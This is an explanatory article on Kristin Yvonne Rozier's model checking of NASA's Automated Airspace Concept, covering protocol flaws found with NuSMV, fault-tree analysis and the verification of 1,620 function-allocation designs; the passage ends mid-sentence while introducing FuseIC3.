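# Kristin Yvonne Rozier's model checking of NASA's Automated Airspace Concept

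## The air traffic problem and the method used to study it

Between 2012 and 2016, the computer scientist Kristin Yvonne Rozier and two successive groups of collaborators applied model checking to the Automated Airspace Concept (AAC), NASA's designs for a more automated air traffic control system. Model checking is an automatic and exhaustive test of a formal model. In the AAC, software takes over much of the work that controllers now do by watching screens and talking to pilots. The researchers first checked whether the parts of one design worked safely together, and later studied how dividing the work differently between the ground and the aircraft affected safety.

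*Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol* (Zhao and Rozier, 2012), the first paper in the series, studied a single protocol. Yang Zhao was at the University of California, Riverside, and Rozier was at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Two later papers studied a wider range of designs. *Comparing Different Functional Allocations in Automated Air Traffic Control Design* (Mattarei, Cimatti and colleagues) appeared in 2015, and *Model Checking at Scale* (Gario, Cimatti and colleagues), which covers 1,620 designs, followed in 2016. Both were joint work by Rozier, who had moved to the University of Cincinnati and then to Iowa State University, and Alessandro Cimatti, Marco Gario, Cristian Mattarei and Stefano Tonetta of Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, Italy. The main tools also came from FBK: the model checker NuSMV, which Zhao and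 Rozier had already used, its successor nuXmv, and xSAP, a program for safety analysis.

### Why NASA wanted to automate separation

Separation assurance is the task of detecting predicted losses of separation and changing routes to prevent them. A loss of separation (LOS) occurs when two aircraft come closer than the permitted minimum, which Mattarei and colleagues give as 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Engineers call a predicted LOS a conflict. Two aircraft in an LOS are still some distance from colliding. *A Review of Function Allocation and En Route Separation Assurance*, a 2016 survey for NASA by Lewis, Aweiss and colleagues, describes an LOS as a significant but routine event. Collision avoidance is a separate task that deals with distances in feet rather than miles and times in seconds rather than minutes.

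Controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart today because pilots, at airliner speeds and in cloud, cannot see other traffic early enough to act, and until recently civil aircraft had no reliable electronic means of observing one another. This has kept mid-air collisions very rare, but it limits traffic to what controllers can monitor. In *Transforming the NAS* (2004), Erzberger put the number of aircraft that one controller can safely monitor in a sector at about 15. For years, airspace was divided into smaller sectors to handle more traffic. That had stopped helping in busy regions such as the Northeast Corridor of the United States, because controllers need a minimum amount of room to manoeuvre aircraft and smaller sectors require more coordination with neighbouring ones. A preliminary study that Erzberger cites found that the legal separation distances alone would allow several times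 as much traffic.

Forecasts of traffic growth made the limit look urgent. Erzberger expected demand to at least double by 2020, and more than a decade later FBK's project page, *Formal Comparative Analysis for the Automated Air Traffic Control Design*, predicted that traffic would grow fourfold over the following twenty years. These forecasts help explain NASA's interest in the research, but none of the safety results depends on them.

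### The three layers of the Automated Airspace Concept

Heinz Erzberger of NASA Ames designed the AAC in layers because its central program could not be relied on alone. That program would compute conflict-free routes up to 20 minutes ahead and send them to aircraft by data link, without a controller's approval. Erzberger expected it to exceed a million lines of code, far too many for the rigorous verification that safety-critical software needs. A second program, the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE), would therefore back it up on separate computers. TSAFE, estimated at 20,000 lines, would look only three or four minutes ahead and order a simple climb, descent or turn. The larger program would then work out how to return the aircraft to its planned route. The last defence was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners already carried.

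Later papers call the central program the AutoResolver and give controllers a larger role. Zhao and Rozier examined a protocol that Erzberger and Heere had proposed, in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, as a transitional step towards the full system. In the version Zhao and Rozier describe, the AutoResolver has no data link to the aircraft, so a controller must approve its solutions and pass them on. Between three minutes and one minute before a predicted LOS, TSAFE alerts the controller, who can hand the aircraft over to TSAFE, resolve the conflict manually, or wait. When less than one minute remains, TSAFE takes control without the controller's approval and gives it back once the conflict is over. TCAS advises the pilot directly, without approval from the ground. A pilot who receives several instructions obeys TCAS first, then TSAFE, then the controller.

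The boundaries between the layers vary slightly from paper to paper, as in *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, a later NASA Ames paper by Tang. The 2015 team kept Zhao and Rozier's figures.

| Layer | Where it runs | Zhao and Rozier | Erzberger and Heere | Tang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResolver (strategic) | Ground | 20 to 3 minutes before LOS | About 30 to 2 minutes | 20 to 2 minutes |
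| TSAFE (tactical) | Ground | Under 3 minutes before LOS | Under 2 minutes | 2 minutes or less |
| TCAS (collision avoidance) | Each aircraft | Under 30 seconds before a collision | About 20 to 35 seconds | Under 45 seconds |

All of this was a proposal at the time, and much of it still is. Tang expected TSAFE to begin as an aid to controllers and wrote that the move to a fully autonomous system "could take decades".

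### Two sets of designs under one name

The name AAC covers two sets of designs, which differ in where the separation software runs. In the concept of Erzberger and his colleagues, which was studied from 2012, the strategic and tactical layers both run on the ground. Lewis and colleagues use the name only for this concept. They contrast it with Autonomous Flight Rules, a rival concept from NASA's Langley Research Center in which crews with the right equipment take full responsibility for their own separation. The designs of 2015 and 2016 draw on both ideas and let aircraft separated from the ground share the airspace with aircraft that separate themselves. These designs started from a separate NASA research plan, but the web address of FBK's project site for them also includes the initials AAC.

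These later designs address function allocation, the question of which agent, on the ground or on board, should perform each part of separation assurance. Lewis and colleagues also distinguish between human and automated agents, and point out that every assignment of functions to agents gives a different architecture. The team in Trento and Cincinnati worked mainly on the split between ground and aircraft. They call an aircraft ground-separated (GSEP) if it always relies on ground control for separation, as airliners do now, and self-separating (SSEP) if it carries its own software for detecting and resolving conflicts. In the designs that Mattarei and colleagues modelled in 2015, an SSEP handles strategic separation itself, leaves tactical separation to the ground, and can ask the ground to take over strategic separation when something goes wrong. The 2016 designs also vary this division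 of strategic and tactical separation.

Self-separating aircraft need to know where other aircraft are and where they intend to go. They get this information through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), a radio system by which aircraft broadcast their position and, in some of these designs, their intended route. According to the 2015 paper, US rules required all aircraft to have the transmitter, ADS-B Out, by 2020 but left the receiver, ADS-B In, optional. In the slides Mattarei and colleagues used to present the work, SSEPs have both and GSEPs have only the transmitter. A GSEP can therefore send its plans to an SSEP but cannot receive the SSEP's broadcasts directly.

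If one aircraft is controlled from the ground and another by its crew, each side may leave a conflict to the other, or both may act and make it worse. Self-separating traffic could be kept in its own airspace, but Lewis and colleagues note that if that airspace is poor, operators could lose the commercial reason to buy the equipment. They found "no clear winner" between air and ground control overall, and expected a future system to need elements of both.

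They also acknowledged the limits of the usual ways of comparing designs. Experiments with real pilots and controllers reveal a great deal about how people cope, but they are expensive and their samples are small. Computer simulation can run many more flights, but rare events are still hard to count, and a result for one procedure may not apply to another. Model checking addresses the problem of rare events by considering every behaviour that the model allows, however unlikely. This requires a much simpler model, and Lewis and colleagues warn that a bare assignment of functions to agents misses practical details that are very important in operation.

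### Model checking on three states

A toy model of two aircraft shows how the method works. It has three states: Apart, in which no LOS is expected; Conflict, in which the planned routes will bring the aircraft too close; and LOS. From each state, the model can move only to the states on the right of the arrow.

- Apart → Apart or Conflict
- Conflict → Apart or LOS
- LOS → Apart

A run is any endless path along these arrows that starts in Apart. The step from Conflict back to Apart represents a timely change of route, and the step from Conflict to LOS represents a failure to act.

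Model checking also requires a property, written in a temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) states what must hold along every run. In the formula G(not LOS), G means "globally", or at every moment, so the formula requires that no run ever reaches LOS. The toy model violates this property, and a model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks it: Apart, Conflict, LOS. An engineer can use this sequence to identify which step the design should have prevented. Suppose the remedy is a controller who always acts in time. The arrow from Conflict to LOS disappears, and the property holds because no run can reach LOS. This proves the property only for the model, and the checker cannot establish whether real controllers always act in time.

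Computation tree logic (CTL) can also express that some run is possible. In AG(EF LOS), AG means "at every moment on every path" and EF means "some path leads eventually to", so the formula means that an LOS is possible from every state the model can reach. It holds in the original toy model and fails once the controller is added. LTL has no equivalent. The nearest formula, G(F LOS), is true only if every run reaches an LOS again and again, so the run that stays in Apart forever makes it false.

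Mattarei and colleagues first checked that an LOS was possible in a model of the airspace with no separation agents. If aircraft could not lose separation even when nobody was separating them, every controller would have passed the later test, and passing would not have shown that a controller worked. They then added the controllers and checked whether an LOS could still occur. Zhao and Rozier made a similar check in CTL, confirming that the controller in their model could take each of the three options open before the one-minute mark. They found LTL more natural for most other requirements.

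Real models have far more than three states. Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible combinations, which computer scientists call the state explosion. Zhao and Rozier's full model has 97 such variables, giving about 1.6 × 10²⁹ combinations, and the largest of the 2015 models has 353, giving roughly 10¹⁰⁶. Not all of these combinations can occur, but no computer could check them one by one.

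Symbolic model checkers such as NuSMV and nuXmv get round this by representing sets of states as formulas. If one variable in a 97-variable model records whether TSAFE controls Aircraft 1, the formula "TSAFE controls Aircraft 1" picks out half of all combinations without listing any. In the classic procedure, the checker starts with a formula for the initial states, computes a formula for everything reachable in one more step, combines the two, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the final set contains no LOS, the property G(not LOS) holds; otherwise, the checker works backwards to a counterexample. The formulas can still grow too large to handle, so the modeler has to decide what to leave out.

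### Fault trees and minimal cutsets

The discussion so far has assumed that every component works. To study what happens when components fail, safety engineers use fault trees. The top of the tree is the unwanted event, here an LOS, and the AND and OR gates below it show which combinations of faults can cause it. Erzberger reports an early fault tree analysis of the AAC that considered four general types of fault, using figures from historical data and from assumptions about future traffic management. It suggested that the expected time between collisions would be longer than under the current system, though Erzberger thought it was too early for a definitive statement.

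Suppose the toy model now has two independent safeguards for resolving each conflict, a radio instruction from the ground and software on board. If only one fails, the other still turns the aircraft away. An LOS therefore requires both faults, so the tree has a single AND gate with two leaves. The pair {radio fault, software fault} is a cutset, a set of faults that together can cause the unwanted event. It is a minimal cutset because neither fault is enough alone.

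Now suppose that the on-board software gets its traffic data over that same radio. A radio fault then disables both safeguards, so {radio fault} is a minimal cutset and the radio is a single point of failure. The radio and software faults together can still cause an LOS, but the pair is no longer a minimal cutset because the radio fault is enough on its own. A list of equipment would not show the difference between the two designs, since each has the same two safeguards.

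On their slides, Mattarei and colleagues define a cutset in terms of model checking, as a set of faults for which the model has a counterexample that triggers them. A cutset is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also a cutset. The analyst adds faulty behaviour to each component, and xSAP then searches for every minimal cutset and builds the fault tree from the model. The 2015 paper describes safety assessment at the time as still largely manual and prone to error. Automation also made it practical to compute a separate tree for every design and compare them.

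## Checking one design for gaps between its parts

By 2012, engineers had closely examined the AutoResolver, TSAFE and TCAS one at a time, and they expected a system of correct parts to behave correctly. Zhao and Rozier pointed out that nobody had verified how the parts work together, and that simulating the whole concept would take too long to guide a design that was still changing. They therefore checked the coordination protocol, the rules that determine who may instruct an aircraft at a given moment and which instruction the pilot obeys. A journal version of the study followed in 2014.

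Under these rules, the controller is in charge of an aircraft until handing it to TSAFE, or until TSAFE takes over in the last minute before a predicted LOS. After a handover, the controller should send the aircraft nothing until the conflict is over. Pilots still rank TCAS above TSAFE and TSAFE above the controller. The handover happens entirely on the ground, and no message tells the pilot about it.

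### The model and its assumptions

Zhao and Rozier built a NuSMV model from Erzberger and Heere's description of the protocol in ordinary English and about 100 person-hours of interviews with the system's architects. The model has four kinds of module. The first represents an aircraft, including its pilot and TCAS, and is copied for each aircraft. The second represents TSAFE. The third represents the controller and the AutoResolver, whose solutions reach aircraft only through the controller. The fourth is an environment that produces conflicts.

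The model contains no positions, speeds or routes, and time passes in steps. For each pair of aircraft, a variable records whether TSAFE has no alert, an alert with more than a minute left, or one with less than a minute left. A resolution, the instruction meant to end a conflict, is only a yes-or-no signal addressed to a particular aircraft. When TSAFE resolves a conflict between Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 2, the model leaves open whether the instruction goes to one of them or to both, and the checker covers every case. Each pilot has a list of at most three outstanding instructions, one from each source, and carries out one per step in order of priority.

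The awkward cases arise when one aircraft is in two conflicts at once, which takes three aircraft. For example, TSAFE may be handling its urgent conflict with one neighbour while a more distant conflict is on the AutoResolver's list. The system's designers agreed, based on their expertise rather than a proof, that three aircraft were enough to cover every meaningful case. Even with three, the model needed 97 yes-or-no variables. Building it and a simplified version took about three person-months.

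Zhao and Rozier made four assumptions:

- At least one of the three programs detects every conflict.
- Every resolution is correct, so a pilot who carries it out ends the conflict.
- Controllers never give a wrong instruction or omit a necessary one, and pilots always respond correctly and in time.
- No hardware fails and no message goes missing.

Because of these assumptions, passing the check doesn't show that the design is safe when software has a bug, a controller is tired or a radio breaks. The assumptions also make a failed check easier to interpret, because if aircraft can get into danger while every person and program does its job perfectly, the fault must be in the rules.

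### Checking the properties before the protocol

A model checker compares a model with a property, and either can be wrong. Zhao and Rozier wrote two sets of properties. The validation properties test whether the model matches the design, and come directly from sentences in Erzberger and Heere's paper. For example, one sentence requires TSAFE to send its advisory immediately once the controller has told it to act. Zhao and Rozier turned this into G(controller's order → X TSAFE's advisory), where X means "at the next step". When a validation property failed, they worked out by hand whether the mistake was in the model or the formula. The verification properties test whether the design is safe, and come mainly from conversations with the designers about what must never happen.

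A mistake in writing an LTL formula can make it true of every possible run or of none. If it is true of every run, it passes whatever the design. To catch such mistakes, Zhao and Rozier used LTL satisfiability checking, which runs the model checker on a "universal" model that allows every possible sequence of values. If the universal model satisfies the negation of a formula, no run can satisfy the formula. They tested each LTL and invariant property, its negation, and all these properties together, because requirements that make sense individually can still contradict one another. Each check took less than a minute. They left out the CTL properties, for which this test is much harder than model checking.

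The most instructive error was in a fairness constraint. Modelers use such constraints to exclude runs in which the system never makes progress, by limiting the check to runs in which some condition recurs forever. TSAFE alerts are rare, perhaps one or two on an average day, and Zhao and Rozier wanted to keep consecutive alerts distinct, so they chose the condition "no TSAFE alert". But one of their verification properties, LTL-6, requires every TSAFE alert to end eventually:

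G(alert → F no alert)

The fairness constraint restricted the check to runs satisfying G F(no alert), in which a moment without an alert always lies ahead. Every such run satisfies LTL-6 automatically. The checker was in effect testing this formula:

G F(no alert) → G(alert → F no alert)

Under the original fairness constraints, LTL-6 is true in every model, including one in which TSAFE never sends an instruction. Ordinary satisfiability checking had missed the problem because LTL-6 is a sensible formula on its own. Zhao and Rozier found it only when they added the fairness constraints to the check. They then weakened the constraint to exclude only runs that stay forever at "alert with more than a minute left". Time must still advance, but an alert can now stay urgent forever, so LTL-6 is no longer true in every model. It held on the full model under the new constraint.

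The first version of another property, LTL-8, was meaningful but too strict. It required that an aircraft never carry out a controller's command while the controller is not in charge of the aircraft. NuSMV returned a run in which the controller sends Aircraft 1 a command and hands the aircraft to TSAFE, and the pilot then carries out the command. The design allows this because TSAFE's advisory will supersede the controller's command. Zhao and Rozier rewrote LTL-8 to accept a run if the pilot does not carry out the controller's command before the controller regains control, or if the pilot eventually carries out a TSAFE command. The new version also failed, and its counterexample showed a real flaw.

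### A simplified model for quick answers

Checking all the properties on the full model took more than nine hours on a workstation with 36 gigabytes of memory, which is too slow for designers who want to try out a change. Zhao and Rozier therefore simplified the model by deleting the rules for how the aircraft variables change. The variables then take random values at each step, so a pilot may carry out an instruction that nobody sent or ignore a real one. Checking the simplified model took about half an hour.

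The simplified model allows every run of the full model and many others. An LTL or invariant property must hold on every run, so if it holds on the simplified model, it also holds on the full one. A failure on the simplified model is inconclusive, because the run that violates the property may be impossible in the full model. For instance, the rule that pilots obey TCAS before TSAFE failed on the simplified model, where pilots act at random, but held on the full one. A CTL property that requires some run to exist may be true of the simplified model but false of the full one, because the simplification may have added the only such run.

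Of the twelve properties the paper lists, six passed on the simplified model and needed no further check. The other six required the full model.

| Property | Requirement | Simplified model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL-6 | Every TSAFE alert eventually ends | Fails | Holds |
| LTL-7 | TSAFE eventually gives back control | Fails | Holds |
| LTL-8 | After a handover to TSAFE, the controller's earlier command does not prevail | Fails | Fails |
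| LTL-9 | Pilots carry out older TSAFE resolutions before newer ones | Fails | Fails |
| INV-2 | TSAFE and the controller never control the same aircraft at once | Holds | Holds |

### Two flaws in the protocol

The counterexample to LTL-8 depends on a command sent at the last moment:

1. TSAFE detects a conflict between Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 3 with less than a minute to LOS. It generates a manoeuvre for Aircraft 3 alone.
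2. TSAFE notifies the controller that it will take control of both aircraft, and sends the manoeuvre to Aircraft 3. Just before TSAFE takes control of Aircraft 1, the controller sends that aircraft a command.
3. The pilot of Aircraft 1 has received nothing of higher priority and carries out the controller's command.

Everyone followed the rules. The controller was still in charge when the command went out, and the pilot obeyed the highest-ranking instruction available. TSAFE did not contact Aircraft 1 because only Aircraft 3 had to change course. But the controller's command did not account for the urgent conflict, so it could bring the two aircraft back into danger. INV-2 still holds, because TSAFE and the controller are never formally in charge together. The designers therefore required TSAFE to send a "hold current route" command to an aircraft in Aircraft 1's situation. This command outranks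 the controller's, so Aircraft 1 stays on its route while Aircraft 3 changes course.

In the counterexample to LTL-9, the outdated instruction comes from TSAFE itself:

1. TSAFE detects a conflict between Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 3, again with less than a minute left, and sends a manoeuvre to Aircraft 1.
2. TCAS raises an alert in Aircraft 1, and the pilot must obey it immediately.
3. TSAFE detects a new conflict between Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 2. Because Aircraft 1 has not yet carried out the earlier manoeuvre, TSAFE tries to resolve both conflicts together, this time with manoeuvres for Aircraft 2 and Aircraft 3 only.
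4. The pilot of Aircraft 1 completes the TCAS manoeuvre and goes on to the next instruction on the list, which is TSAFE's original one.

Aircraft 2 and Aircraft 3 are now flying a solution that assumes Aircraft 1 will not make that manoeuvre. The protocol had no rule for when a new TSAFE resolution replaces an old one. The designers added a requirement that TSAFE tell the aircraft that the old resolution is no longer valid. Zhao and Rozier found another remedy by experimenting with the model. TSAFE could give the aircraft time to carry out one resolution before issuing the next. That also removes the counterexample, though it would presumably delay the response to the new conflict.

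In both cases, an aircraft that did not need to move received no message, and its pilot still had an instruction that no longer fitted the situation. Tests of TSAFE alone could easily miss this, because the manoeuvres it generated were correct.

### Specification as the bottleneck

Running the checker was a small part of the work. Rozier reported in *Specification* (2016) that preparing the inputs to this study took more than 100 person-hours, while the checking took less than 10 hours. The two models took three person-months, which suggests an even wider gap. For the later study of 1,620 designs, Rozier put the inputs at over 1,000 person-hours and automatic verification at an average of about five minutes per design.

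In 2012, Zhao and Rozier argued that specification debugging, which tests the properties themselves, deserved more attention. Four years later, Rozier called specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying aerospace and other autonomous systems. According to her, some critical systems at NASA never have a formal set of requirements, and some teams define theirs only when testing begins. Others mix descriptions of how the system is built with statements of how it should behave, sometimes in the same sentence. She cites estimates that 70% of faults enter a system in the early design phases, but engineers find 96.5% of faults later, during integration and testing. Removing a fault at acceptance or in operation costs an estimated 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early.

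Besides satisfiability checking, Rozier discusses three ways of testing specifications. Vacuity checking looks for parts of a formula that make no difference to the result. LTL-6, for example, would hold vacuously in a model where no alert ever occurred. Realizability checking determines whether any system could meet the requirements however its environment behaved, but it takes a great deal of computation. Coverage checking looks for behaviour that the requirements do not address, and researchers have proposed many definitions of coverage. These methods would probably not have caught the error in the first version of LTL-8, which was neither trivial nor impossible to satisfy. It forbade something the designers allowed, and recognising this required a counterexample and someone who knew the design.

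Rozier also wanted better ways of obtaining specifications. Software can extract them from existing programs, but early in a design nobody has written the code. Rozier's later work has continued in this area. *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions* (2025), which Rozier co-wrote, cites a 2019 paper on satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL, a variant of LTL with time bounds, and a 2022 study of specification patterns in aerospace telemetry. Rozier's keynote abstract for TIME 2026, a conference on temporal reasoning, concerns the wider gap between formal methods research and practice in flight systems, not specification in particular.

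### The probability of an unresolved conflict

The 2012 study could show that a protocol permitted a dangerous sequence of events, but not how likely the sequence was. The AAC's designers wanted to compare ways of allocating functions among its components. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Comparative Analysis of Automated Air Traffic Control Systems* (2014), Zhao and Rozier therefore calculated the probability of an unresolved conflict under several design options, using PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour.

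Zhao and Rozier built two kinds of Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next move depends only on the present state. They used a discrete-time chain, which moves in fixed steps, for the separation algorithms, which work over set time ranges. For the appearance of conflicts in a sector and for pilots' reaction times, they used a continuous-time chain, in which events can occur at any moment, each at a given average rate. The 2012 model had assumed that pilots always respond in time.

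Suppose, for illustration, that pilots take 20 seconds to react on average. In a simple continuous-time chain, the probability that a pilot has still not reacted after t seconds is e^(−t/20), or about 22% after 30 seconds and 5% after 60. A designer could use this to estimate the effect of changing TSAFE's one-minute threshold. The formula also implies that a pilot who has not reacted for a minute is no more likely to react in the next second than one who has just received the instruction. Real pilots are unlikely to behave that way, and Zhao and Rozier present the Markov treatment of reaction times as a simplification. The results also depend on the rates the modelers put in, which are hard to know for a system that does not yet exist.

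The two studies led to the choice of symbolic model checking, without probabilities, for exploring a wider range of designs. But in 2016 Rozier and the Trento team concluded that neither technique had scaled well enough to capture all the relevant details of even a single design at once.

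## Building and checking 1,620 designs

The 2012 model recorded only whether two aircraft were in conflict and how urgent the conflict was. That isn't enough to compare function allocations, because the ground and the aircraft may have different information about where each aircraft intends to fly. Mattarei and colleagues therefore gave every aircraft a planned route, in a form simple enough for a model checker.

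### Conflict areas and time windows

The model replaces routes with labels, which the team calls conflict areas. For a given period, two aircraft have the same label if their planned routes would bring them too close together, and different labels otherwise. In the paper's example, Aircraft 1 can choose between two routes and Aircraft 2 between three, and two of the six combinations produce a conflict. The model records only which combinations conflict, so an area has no position on a map, and area 1 is no closer to area 2 than to area 3.

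Each aircraft has one label for each of four time windows. The Current window covers the next 30 seconds, the range of TCAS. Near and Mid together cover the tactical range, up to three minutes ahead, and Far covers the strategic range, from three to 20 minutes. Two aircraft are in an LOS if they share an area in the Current window, and are predicted to enter one if they share an area in a later window.

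The windows shift as time passes. This table follows two aircraft through one shift, using the areas from the paper's example.

| | Current | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1, at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aircraft 2, at the start | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Aircraft 1, one shift later | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Aircraft 2, one shift later | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, both aircraft have area 1 in the Far window, so the model predicts an LOS. After the shift, every label has moved one window closer, each aircraft has a new Far label, and the conflict is in the Mid window. If neither route changes, the conflict will reach the Current window after two more shifts. To prevent the LOS, a separation agent has to move one of the aircraft to a different area before then.

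The model alternates between a communication phase, in which the aircraft and the ground exchange intentions and resolutions, and a manoeuvring phase, in which the windows shift. An early version allowed only one communication step between manoeuvres. The team discovered that this was too few when they rebuilt Zhao and Rozier's protocol in the new form and one of the 2012 counterexamples could not occur. That counterexample requires an aircraft to receive messages from several separation agents before it next manoeuvres. The team then allowed several communication steps, because a single step would have hidden this kind of failure in every design.

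In the model, an aircraft resolves a conflict by switching to another area, but the model does not record whether a real aircraft could fly the corresponding route in time. The model also has no clock. Each shift moves every label by one window, even though the Far window covers 17 minutes and the Current window covers half a minute. A counterexample can therefore show that a message arrived after a manoeuvre, but not how many seconds late it was. Mattarei and colleagues also assume that each component works correctly unless they deliberately give it a fault, so they do not test the algorithms that compute routes.

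The 2015 and 2016 studies both consider at most four aircraft in a single conflict. Mattarei and colleagues defend this limit by citing Erzberger and Heere, who say that conflicts between more than two aircraft are exceedingly rare. Gario and colleagues add that four aircraft are enough to produce every pairing of GSEPs and SSEPs, and that the limit applies to each conflict, not to the whole airspace. Neither argument rules out a failure that needs five aircraft, and rarity is a weak defence because the main attraction of model checking is that it covers rare events.

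### Six design choices

In 2015, the team built one large model and obtained its variants by switching parts on and off. Every variant divided work between SSEPs and the ground in the same way. The variants differed in their mix of aircraft, in whether GSEPs broadcast their Far intentions, and in whether SSEPs sent theirs to the ground. Five mixes and four combinations of the two communication options give 20 configurations. The version with only GSEPs had 122 yes-or-no variables. With three aircraft of each type and ground control switched on, the model had 353 variables and 4,110 AND gates, a measure of how much logic determines the next state.

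This single model was too rigid to cover every design NASA was considering. Gario and colleagues kept the conflict areas and time windows but built the new model from separate components. They derived six design choices, which they call dimensions, from NASA's informal proposals.

| Design choice | Options | Full space | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation agent for SSEPs | Ground, aircraft, or aircraft with possible handover to the ground; chosen separately for tactical and strategic separation | 9 | 9 |
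| Aircraft mix | Four aircraft, of which zero to four are SSEPs | 5 | 5 |
| Burdening rule | In a conflict between a GSEP and an SSEP, the GSEP moves, the SSEP moves, or there is no rule | 3 | 3 |
| Communication steps | One or two | 2 | 2 |
| On-board software | Simple, asymmetric or non-receptive | 3 | 3 |
| Information sharing | How much of their planned routes GSEPs send to SSEPs, and SSEPs send to the ground | 25 | 2 |

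The handover option covers situations such as a backup after a fault, privileged traffic corridors and regions where the ground takes over responsibility. If a design has no burdening rule, each agent picks its own and applies it consistently, so two agents may disagree about who should move.

The three kinds of on-board software differ in how they treat other SSEPs. The simple version computes a resolution without considering what the others will do. The asymmetric version takes their expected resolutions into account. For the non-receptive version, the modelers assume that SSEPs will resolve the conflicts among themselves, without specifying an algorithm, to show how a design would perform with perfect on-board software.

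The choices other than information sharing give 9 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 810 combinations. Information flows from GSEPs to SSEPs and from SSEPs to the ground, and each flow has five possible levels: nothing, the Current window only, or everything up to Near, Mid or Far. That gives 25 ways to share information, and 810 × 25 = 20,250 designs in all. NASA's experts decided that SSEPs should always send everything to the ground, and that GSEPs should share either the Current window only or everything up to Far. This left two ways to share information, and 810 × 2 = 1,620 designs.

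According to Gario and colleagues, the tools could have handled the full design space, but NASA's experts chose the designs that interested them most. The exhaustive analysis does not cover designs in which SSEPs withhold part of their plans from the ground, or in which GSEPs share an intermediate amount. All SSEPs within a design are identical, so no design mixes two kinds of on-board software.

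### Assembling models from components and contracts

All the designs share an architecture of four aircraft, ground control, an ADS-B network that connects the aircraft to one another, and a separate communication layer that connects them to the ground. Keeping the two networks apart lets the modelers give them different faults and delays.

The team used parameters to adapt the components to each design. For example, they modelled a single general type of aircraft, which they turned into a GSEP by assigning both tactical and strategic separation to the ground and removing the ADS-B receiver. Where parameters weren't enough, as with the on-board software, they wrote several versions of the component.

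With this approach, components that work separately may not fit together. To reduce that risk, the team wrote more than 130 contracts in LTL, using OCRA, an FBK tool for describing architectures. Each contract is a formal statement of what a component guarantees, given what it may assume about its surroundings.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the contract for an aircraft requires every conflict to lead eventually to a new route:

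G(conflict → F new route)

The aircraft contains on-board software and a pilot, which have their own contracts:

G(conflict → F instruction)

G(instruction → F new route)

OCRA checks whether the contracts for the software and the pilot together imply the contract for the aircraft. Here they do, because an instruction follows every conflict and a new route follows every instruction. The team then checks the software and the pilot against their own contracts. If both pass, the aircraft satisfies its contract too. When the team replaces the simple software with the asymmetric version, it has to check only the new software. Gario and colleagues compare these checks to unit tests, which test one piece of a program at a time.

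To write the contracts, the team and NASA also had to decide which component was responsible for what, and those discussions led to the three versions of the on-board software. The team still model checked each design as a whole. OCRA combined the design's components into one large file in SMV, the input language of nuXmv, which then analysed the file. Gario and colleagues left proving properties from contracts alone to future work.

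### Testing the generated models

OCRA generated three versions of each design, or 4,860 models. The airspace version has no working separation agents, the nominal version has agents and no faults, and the extended version includes 95 possible faults. Nobody could inspect so many models by hand, so the team also automated the work of validating them.

| Version | Validation of the model | Verification of the design |
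|---|---|---|
| Airspace | 18 CTL and 24 LTL properties | None |
| Nominal | 29 LTL properties | 24 LTL properties and 30 invariants |
| Extended | 137 CTL and 29 LTL properties | 24 LTL properties and 30 invariants |

The team knew in advance what result each validation property should give, and stopped the analysis if it got any other. In the airspace version, as in 2015, an LOS must be able to occur and to end. In the extended version, the CTL properties show that each fault can occur, and the LTL properties show that permanent faults behave as permanent and transient faults as transient.

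In the 2015 study, Mattarei and colleagues found that some combinations of faults in their model forced another fault to occur. Suppose faults A and B together always trigger fault C, and C alone can cause an LOS. The checker can then never find {A, B} by itself, only {A, B, C}, which it discards because C is enough. The fault tree therefore omits {A, B}, a real cause of an LOS. The team added checks that every fault can be present or absent regardless of the others.

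Communication faults caused a similar problem. At first, one fault covered every kind of communication failure, from a single lost message to a permanent loss of contact. Because a permanent loss could cause an LOS without any other fault, the fault tree left out every larger combination that included a communication failure. The team added a partial failure that could occur only a limited number of times, which let them check whether a design could recover from a brief interruption.

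### The cost of the computation

The 2016 models had an average of 10¹⁰⁷ states, slightly more than the largest model of 2015. Gario and colleagues checked 346 properties per design on a cluster with 72 processor cores. Because the designs are independent, the cluster could analyse many at once.

Checking the LTL properties took about five minutes per model, or about 135 hours for 1,620 models if the checks ran one after another. Validation and the search for minimal cutsets were harder. Validation involves CTL, for which the team used binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing formulas that can still become very large. The cluster finished both steps within an hour for most designs, but needed several hours for about a tenth of them.

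The team made its models and specifications public, listing FBK's *nasa aac* site as their location. The 2016 conference's software and data reviewers gave the material their highest mark, according to *CAREER Theoretical Foundations of the UAS in the NAS Problem*, a summary of Rozier's research on unmanned aircraft. Researchers later used the 1,620 models to test faster ways of checking large families of designs.

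### Reusing what the checker has learned

For the LTL properties, nuXmv used the IC3 algorithm, which Bradley published in 2011. In its basic form, IC3 checks safety properties, which require that the model never reach a bad state such as an LOS. It builds a sequence of formulas called frames. Frame 0 describes the initial states. Each later frame includes every state the model can reach within a given number of steps, and possibly some it cannot reach. A frame consists of clauses, each of which rules out a group of states.

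If the newest frame still contains a bad state, IC3 checks whether any state in the previous frame leads to it. If none does, IC3 adds a clause that rules out the bad state. Otherwise, it repeats the check on the state it found, one frame earlier. A chain that leads back to an initial state is a counterexample. When two neighbouring frames become equal, no step leads out of the set they describe, so the property holds.

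IC3 needs only three frames to check the toy model with a reliable controller. Frame 0 contains the state Apart. No step from Apart leads to LOS, so IC3 can rule out LOS in frame 1, leaving Apart and Conflict. No step from those two states leads to LOS either, so frame 2 is the same as frame 1. This proves that the model never reaches LOS.

Real models may need thousands of clauses, and ordinary IC3 starts from nothing on each new model. That is wasteful when two designs differ in only one choice and share most of their reachable states. Dureja and Rozier, in *FuseIC3* (2017), presented a version of the algorithm that carries the clauses over:

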